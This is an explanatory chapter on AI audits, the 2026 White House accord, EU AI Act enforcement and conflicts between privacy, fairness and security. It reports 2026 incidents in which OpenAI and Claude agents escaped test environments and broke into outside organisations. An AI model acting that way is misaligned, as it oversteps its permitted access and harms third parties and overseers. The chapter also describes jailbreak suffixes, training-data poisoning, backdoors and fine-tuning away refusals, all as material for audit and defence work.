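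Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's outputs. One reason is that attacks are much stronger when the attacker has access to the model's internals. Suppose an auditor wants to know how to alter a 512 by 512 greyscale X-ray so that a model misreads it. With the weights, a single backward pass shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Without them, the auditor could change one pixel at a time and watch the output, but that takes about 262,000 queries for one step of the attack. Other methods estimate the answer with fewer queries but are less exact. An auditor limited to outputs is therefore likely to overestimate a model's robustness.

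Another advantage is that auditors can retrain the model. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may lack the ability or may only have learned to refuse, and its answers can look the same in both cases. An auditor can find out which it is by fine-tuning a copy to stop refusing. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights could also remove the refusals.

Auditors can learn things from a company's documents and staff that they could not learn by testing its models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the *New York Times* saw company emails about OpenAI staff who had raised concerns about the security of its models. The company went ahead without the appropriate checks, months before its models hacked an outside platform. An auditor who only tested the models might not have learned of the staff's concerns.

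An auditor with black-box access can only send queries, so they can't be certain that the model answering is the one customers use. If they also have the weights, they can hash them and compare the result with the hash of the deployed copy.

An auditor who has a model's weights can still run every test that needs only outputs, so the advantages of output-only testing are a weak argument for withholding the weights. Outputs are what affect people, and testing them is enough to answer some questions. For example, anyone can run an employer's hiring tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and many groups can repeat the test at low cost. White-box methods are also immature, and scanners for backdoors, for instance, are unreliable.

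### The security objection

Developers object that each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, and an auditor's office may be easier to break into than a developer's data centre. Auditors who work for several competitors might also carry trade secrets from one to the next.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to audit a model while its weights stay with the developer. The developer can offer an interface through which auditors run their own programs on the model, including attacks and fine-tuning, but cannot download it. For the most sensitive work, auditors can come to the developer's premises and use its computers under supervision. Financial auditors routinely read confidential records on similar terms, with contracts that set penalties for leaks.

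A simple limit on how much data can leave such an interface each day can make stealing a model slow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one gigabyte a day, a dishonest auditor would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy it. The limit would hardly affect an honest auditor, whose results are mostly text and tables. Contracts still have to cover short secrets, such as a list of data sources, because the limit doesn't protect them.

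A developer that supervises auditors' access can watch what they try, fix the particular faults they find before the report comes out, and use the confidentiality agreement to keep the rest private. An audit contract should therefore specify in advance what the auditors may publish and let them keep a sealed record of their first results.

### Protection for people who report flaws

Independent researchers find many of the flaws in deployed AI models. Most companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers who test for jailbreaks can lose their accounts. In the United States, they may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, and about a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research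 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the copyright law for research on AI's trustworthiness, partly because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and under rules for disclosing flaws. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, independent bodies such as universities would vet applicants beforehand, or someone would review suspensions afterwards.

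The EU's Code of Practice includes protections for independent evaluators of models with systemic risk. Signatories give a suitable number of evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model and publishing what they find. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers evaluators the company has accepted, so it offers little protection to outsiders who find a flaw by chance.

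Employees have somewhat firmer protection than academics who find faults from outside. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered people, including contractors, who learn of a breach of the AI Act through their work. California's SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which sets out four layers of control.

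Each company must first have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also prevent models from hacking into systems. Next, an internal team checks that the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026) then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

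None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Companies choose their own auditors, since the text only calls for them to "partner with" one. The reports go to the board committee, and the published text does not require anyone to share them with the government or the public. The text says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but it is hard to see how if they cannot read the results.

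The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company wants its monitoring software to catch at least 80% of an agent's attempts to reach forbidden computers. If the auditor stages 500 attempts and the software catches 410, or 82%, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended, although it misses nearly one attempt in five.

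The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own staff; engaged an outside auditor; published a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
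| 31 January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for the controls; if possible, convened independent board members to review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before the standards those auditors will check are due. The standards are internal, so the minimum may differ across the six companies. The White House says companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines requires auditors to complete any work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a date, and that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

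The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued, in remarks that Duball quotes, that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the risks.

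Self-regulation can work better than this accord does. American stockbrokers belong to a body that writes rules, inspects members and fines them, but a federal agency supervises that body and the law makes membership compulsory for most firms. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Unless a similar law made membership compulsory, a company could leave as soon as it faced a fine.

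A company that breaks its promise might still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and one that advertised an outside audit it never commissioned would be an obvious target. But companies may not worry much about this, because Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI and did not mention the commission.

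### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It usually begins by asking the provider for documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through an interface or with access to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

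The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules on models, giving a false or misleading answer to a formal request, or refusing access to the model. It can therefore fine a company for concealing a failed test even if the failure itself broke no rule.

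The provider has the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For high-risk systems, national authorities will handle most of the enforcement once the duties apply. Most breaches will carry the same maximum fine as for models, but the maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

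### The agent incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers had meant to keep the agent in a closed environment, so the failures were in the developers' containment as well as the models' behaviour.

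Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered external evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

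On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, and nobody had found that either company broke the Act.

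OpenAI also faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse it of breaking the state's computer fraud law and argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Private suits do not depend on a regulator's priorities, and they can force a company to hand over internal emails. But they come only after the damage, and the plaintiffs in this case have to show that a law written for human hackers covers a company whose software acted against its wishes.

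### Whether the Act covers research

The main legal dispute in the EU inquiries concerns the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that the Commission can act on them. The Act's wording supports their doubt, since the exemption covers "any" such activity. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment does not fit that definition well.

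People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this view, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The Commission would have a stronger case if some version of the model the agents ran on was already on the market, because the exemption covers only the period before a model is put on the market.

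Both readings of the exemption cause problems. If it applies, the Act does not cover the stage when developers test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards, even if a test harms outsiders. If the exemption does not apply, a laboratory might have duties under the Act whenever an experiment goes wrong, which lawmakers wanted to avoid. The EU could amend the exemption so that it ends once a test affects computers or people outside the developer's control. Researchers could still experiment freely inside a closed environment, and they would have a legal reason to keep it closed.

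### Federal action against state laws

American states have passed most of the country's binding AI rules, and the federal government is trying to limit them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

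A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute to rely on. One of its arguments is that states may not regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Free speech may be a more promising argument, as xAI's suit over California's training-data law suggests. Lawsuits can also have an effect before any ruling. Colorado replaced its AI act while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it.

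Only Congress could override the state laws as a group. The White House has published a legislative framework that would do so, but Congress has not enacted it, according to the AGORA policy database's entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The bipartisan June draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would not go as far. In September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI safety legislation.

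Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers release the same model in every state. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines costs money without making the model any safer, and small companies are least able to afford the lawyers. A large state can also end up setting the rules for the others, since a developer that has to change its model for California will probably not build a second one for Texas. Some tests also need federal knowledge, such as the National Security Agency's classified benchmark, which the agency is unlikely to share with fifty state governments.

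Defenders of state laws reply that there is no national rule to replace them, and that states can try out different duties and learn from the results. New York City's weak record on bias audits, for example, showed other places that an audit law needs a regulator that looks for violations. The rules for frontier developers have also become more alike without a federal mandate, because New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53. This weakens the complaint about fifty conflicting regimes, at least for the largest models, but less so for hiring tools, where the duties in New York City and Colorado have little in common.

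*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a compromise proposed by OpenAI, called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Companies would get one set of rules, and people in states without an AI law would gain protection. The result would depend on whether states could still set stricter rules than the federal ones. If they could not, developers would get the certainty they want, but the rules would stay at today's level unless Congress kept updating them.

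Overriding the state laws without such a replacement would immediately weaken enforcement. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now risks a penalty in California under SB 53. If Congress overrode that law and enacted nothing else, only the White House accord would apply to the developer, and it has no penalties.

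## Conflicts between security, transparency, fairness and privacy

A measure that improves security, transparency, fairness or privacy can make another of these aims harder to meet. Laws and guidelines usually list the four side by side, as if a provider could improve each one separately. An inspector who checks them one at a time may not notice the conflict.

### Private training and rare groups

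Suppose a hospital trains its X-ray model with differential privacy, which limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. The same rule applies to every record, but the model can lose much more accuracy for some groups of patients than for others.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used handwritten digits to show that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for an underrepresented class. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without differential privacy was 99% accurate on the 2s and 97% on the 8s. A model trained with it (ε = 6.23) was 98% accurate on the 2s but only 77% on the 8s.

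Clipping hurts rare examples more because the model starts out worse at them, so they need larger adjustments. Early in ordinary training, the average adjustment had a length of about 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits, so shrinking both to a length of 1 leaves about a twelfth of the first and more than a third of the second. The noise then does more damage to the 8s because there are fewer of them. A random batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit, so the clipped 8s can move the weights by at most two or three units in total, compared with about 28 for a common digit, while the noise is the same for both. Accuracy on the 8s was still 93% with clipping alone or noise alone, but fell to 77% with both.

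The definition of differential privacy makes some of this loss unavoidable. The privacy bound for k records is about kε, so when ε is 0.1, a group of five can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.65. The model can therefore hardly differ from one trained without them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proves that limiting memorisation, as differential privacy does, reduces accuracy when the data contain many rare cases. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) adds that a model with both strict privacy and high average accuracy must be unfair, although a developer can restore equality by making the model worse for everyone.

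With 500 images and an ε of 6.23, however, the definition left ample room to learn the digit 8. The loss in that experiment came from the training method. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later analysed this method mathematically for a simple image network in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They also found that clipping and noise together suppress learning from rare examples.

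Better methods of private training might narrow the accuracy gap between groups, but the existing ones are unreliable. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues trained models privately on six datasets, and the gap widened on four. Choosing the training settings specifically for private training, instead of reusing the ordinary model's, raised overall accuracy on all six but narrowed the gap on only three. Trying many settings also leaks some extra information about the data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the smallest group does not always lose the most accuracy, and suggests that the complexity of each group's data matters too.

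The groups that lose accuracy may also most need the privacy. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, ran membership inference attacks separately on each group and found that members of small groups were easier to identify, since each person contributes a larger share of what the model learns about the group. Differential privacy reduced this risk, but accuracy for some under-represented groups fell almost to chance. The researchers nevertheless conclude that fairness and privacy are not inherently in conflict, because the results varied with the type of model, the size of the group and the method used to correct bias.

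There is less evidence for language models. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In one set of paired sentences about men and women in various jobs, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped version 50.3% of the time, where 50% is neutral. An ordinary model of the same size did so 58.8% of the time. VaultGemma was not consistently less biased on other tasks, and on some of them all the models were close to guessing, so those results are weak evidence about bias.

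### Adversarial training and harder classes

Adversarial training can widen gaps in accuracy between classes even when every class has the same number of examples. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on a balanced set of small photographs in ten classes. With adversarial training, the error rate on unaltered images rose from 2% to 6% for cars and from 11% to 35% for cats. Cats also gained less protection against attack, with the adversarially trained model recognising about 66% of attacked car images and about 17% of attacked cat images.

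A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a model has to separate two equally common classes using one measurement. The first class is compact, with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second is more varied, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest mistakes is −0.34, which misclassifies about 5% of the compact class and 12% of the varied one. If an attacker can shift any measurement by 1 towards the other class, the averages are effectively −1 and 1. Many of the compact class's measurements then fall near the old cut-off, so the best cut-off moves to 0.24. On unaltered data, it misclassifies only 1% of the compact class but 19% of the varied one.

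The gap widens here because the developer chooses to minimise the average error. A developer who cared most about the worse-off class would pick a different cut-off and accept more mistakes overall. Xu and colleagues proposed a training method along these lines that gives more weight to classes that fall too far behind.

The pattern has persisted in later models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 robust image models and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger gaps in robustness between classes. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models trained on the same ten-class photographs. Some of the correlation may be arithmetic, since the gap is the best class's score minus the worst's, and a model with almost no robustness in any class can't have a large gap.

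The effect can be different for groups of people than for categories such as cats and cars. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary small neural network predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 18.6 percentage points, and an attack raised this gap to 24.2 points. With adversarial training, the gap was 18.3 points before the attack and 18.9 during it. Adversarial training therefore prevented most of the increase from the attack but left the original gap almost unchanged.

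Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the gap during training. Under attack, the gap fell to 9.6 points, and accuracy (averaged over high and low earners) fell by about 3 points. But among people who earned more than $50,000, the model went from being 9.9 points more likely to recognise men as high earners to being 9.8 points more likely to recognise women. An auditor who looked only at the first gap would have missed this reversal.

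### Side effects of other defences

Developers normally test a defence against the attack it is meant to stop. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library that also measures how a defence affects other risks. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model and checked whether differential privacy, which is not meant to stop backdoors, would weaken the backdoor.

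| Poisoned records (of 67,349) | Attack success, ordinary training | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker had few records but had no effect when the attacker had many. It reduced accuracy by up to 2 points with ε = 8 and by up to nearly 8 points with ε = 1. The formal guarantee is practically useless for 67 records even at ε = 1, so the protection in the first row is an experimental result and might not hold against another attack.

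Adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. When Waheed and colleagues copied adversarially trained models by querying them, stronger training often made the copy agree more closely with the original. On a set of face photographs, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66% over the same range, and a less accurate model may simply be easier to imitate. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attacks that infer a person's race or sex.

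These experiments did not cover fairness, and the library cannot yet combine two defences that both change the training procedure, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. A provider that needs both defences therefore has to test the combination itself, on its own data, because most of the side effects varied between datasets.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing details of a model or its data can also weaken its security. For example, an attacker can buy lapsed domains that appear in a published list of training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, or about 40,000 images in a set of 400 million. The attack depended on the list being public, but the researchers also needed the public list to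 discover the problem.

Security engineers have long argued that protection should not depend on secrecy, because secrets tend to leak and outsiders can find flaws only in what they can examine. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key.

This principle fits the software limits on what an AI agent may do, because an attacker who reads a list of permissions can't change them. It fits the model itself less well, because a key's owner can replace it in seconds, while repairing a flaw in a model may take weeks of retraining. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it. That is a good reason to delay publishing a particular flaw, but not to hide how the provider tested the model or how often it failed. Test questions are more like keys, since evaluators can replace them.

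Secrecy about a model protects less than developers might hope. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to compute strings of text that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The strings worked on 88% of test requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers had never seen, but on only 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2.

Providers can reduce the conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail:

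| Reader | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Test methods, overall results, error rates for each group, known limitations |
| Deployer | Also the kinds of input that cause failures, and how to guard against them |
| Auditor | Also the successful attacks, the raw results and supervised access to the weights |
| Regulator | Anything it requests, including the reasons for withholding details from others |

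The provider of the tool that ranks job applicants might tell the public that hidden instructions worked in 3% of tests, tell the employer which file formats to watch for, and show the exact wordings only to the auditor and the regulator, because an applicant could paste them into a CV. Part of this conflict is unavoidable, since a list of working attacks is as useful to an attacker as to an auditor. But most of it can be resolved if the provider does the work of vetting readers, preparing several versions of a report and repairing flaws quickly enough to publish them.

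### Reading conversations to detect abuse

A provider that looks for abuse has to process what its users write, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Three common ways to limit the intrusion each make some kinds of abuse harder to detect.

One way to monitor misuse while protecting privacy is to analyse conversations only in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries, and shows staff only groups with enough different users. In a 2024 test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also exposed a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But the minimum group size that protects the privacy of a patient with a rare disease can also hide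 a lone user asking how to make a nerve agent.

Another way is to delete conversations quickly. Suppose a provider investigates an account after three flags, and an abuser sends one harmful request every three weeks, each with a 50% chance of detection. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, it never has more than two of these requests on file and never investigates. If it keeps records for a year, it has 17 requests on file and a 99.9% chance of at least three flags. It could keep only the flags and delete the text, but then a reviewer could not check whether the flags were correct.

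Storing records for longer increases the risk that thieves will steal them or courts will demand them. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order stayed in force until September.

The provider can also restrict what staff read, for example by letting them open only flagged conversations. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured for its newer classifiers, staff would see at most one exchange in 2,000. But they would not learn which abusive conversations the software had missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would expose many innocent ones and probably find none of the rare abusive ones. The provider can instead plant invented abusive conversations and count how many the software catches, although this covers only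 the kinds of abuse its testers think of.

Better software could reduce how much text people have to read, and secure hardware could run the checks where no employee can see the text. Neither would remove the basic conflict, because identifying an abuser requires using information about an individual.

### Who decides under current law

The AI Act mostly leaves these choices to the provider. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must consider how the Act's requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance" between them. The article does not rank the requirements or set a maximum loss of accuracy for any group. The instructions for use must describe how well the system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate". To measure this, the hospital may need to know its patients' ethnic origin, which Article 4a now permits under strict conditions but does not require.

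The law is clearer about disclosure. Under the AI Act, the public gets a summary of the training data, deployers get more detailed instructions, and authorities get full documentation on request but must keep confidential information secret. California's SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a regulator can check later whether the security argument was genuine.

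EU rules both require and limit the retention of logs used for monitoring. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, and that law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The Act sets no minimum for an ordinary chatbot, so the provider has to decide how long is necessary and justify that period if a data protection authority asks.

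Lawmakers could let providers decide how to balance these goals but require them to record the trade-offs. A provider that adds differential privacy or adversarial training would report the error rate for each group with and without the defence. Small models are easy to train twice, but retraining a large language model would be expensive, so the provider might have to compare smaller versions instead. A hospital using an X-ray model could then see, for example, that private training had lowered the detection rate from 90% to 89% for most patients but from 88% to 75% for a small group. It could decide whether to collect more scans from that group, accept weaker privacy (a larger ε) or have a doctor read those patients' X-rays.
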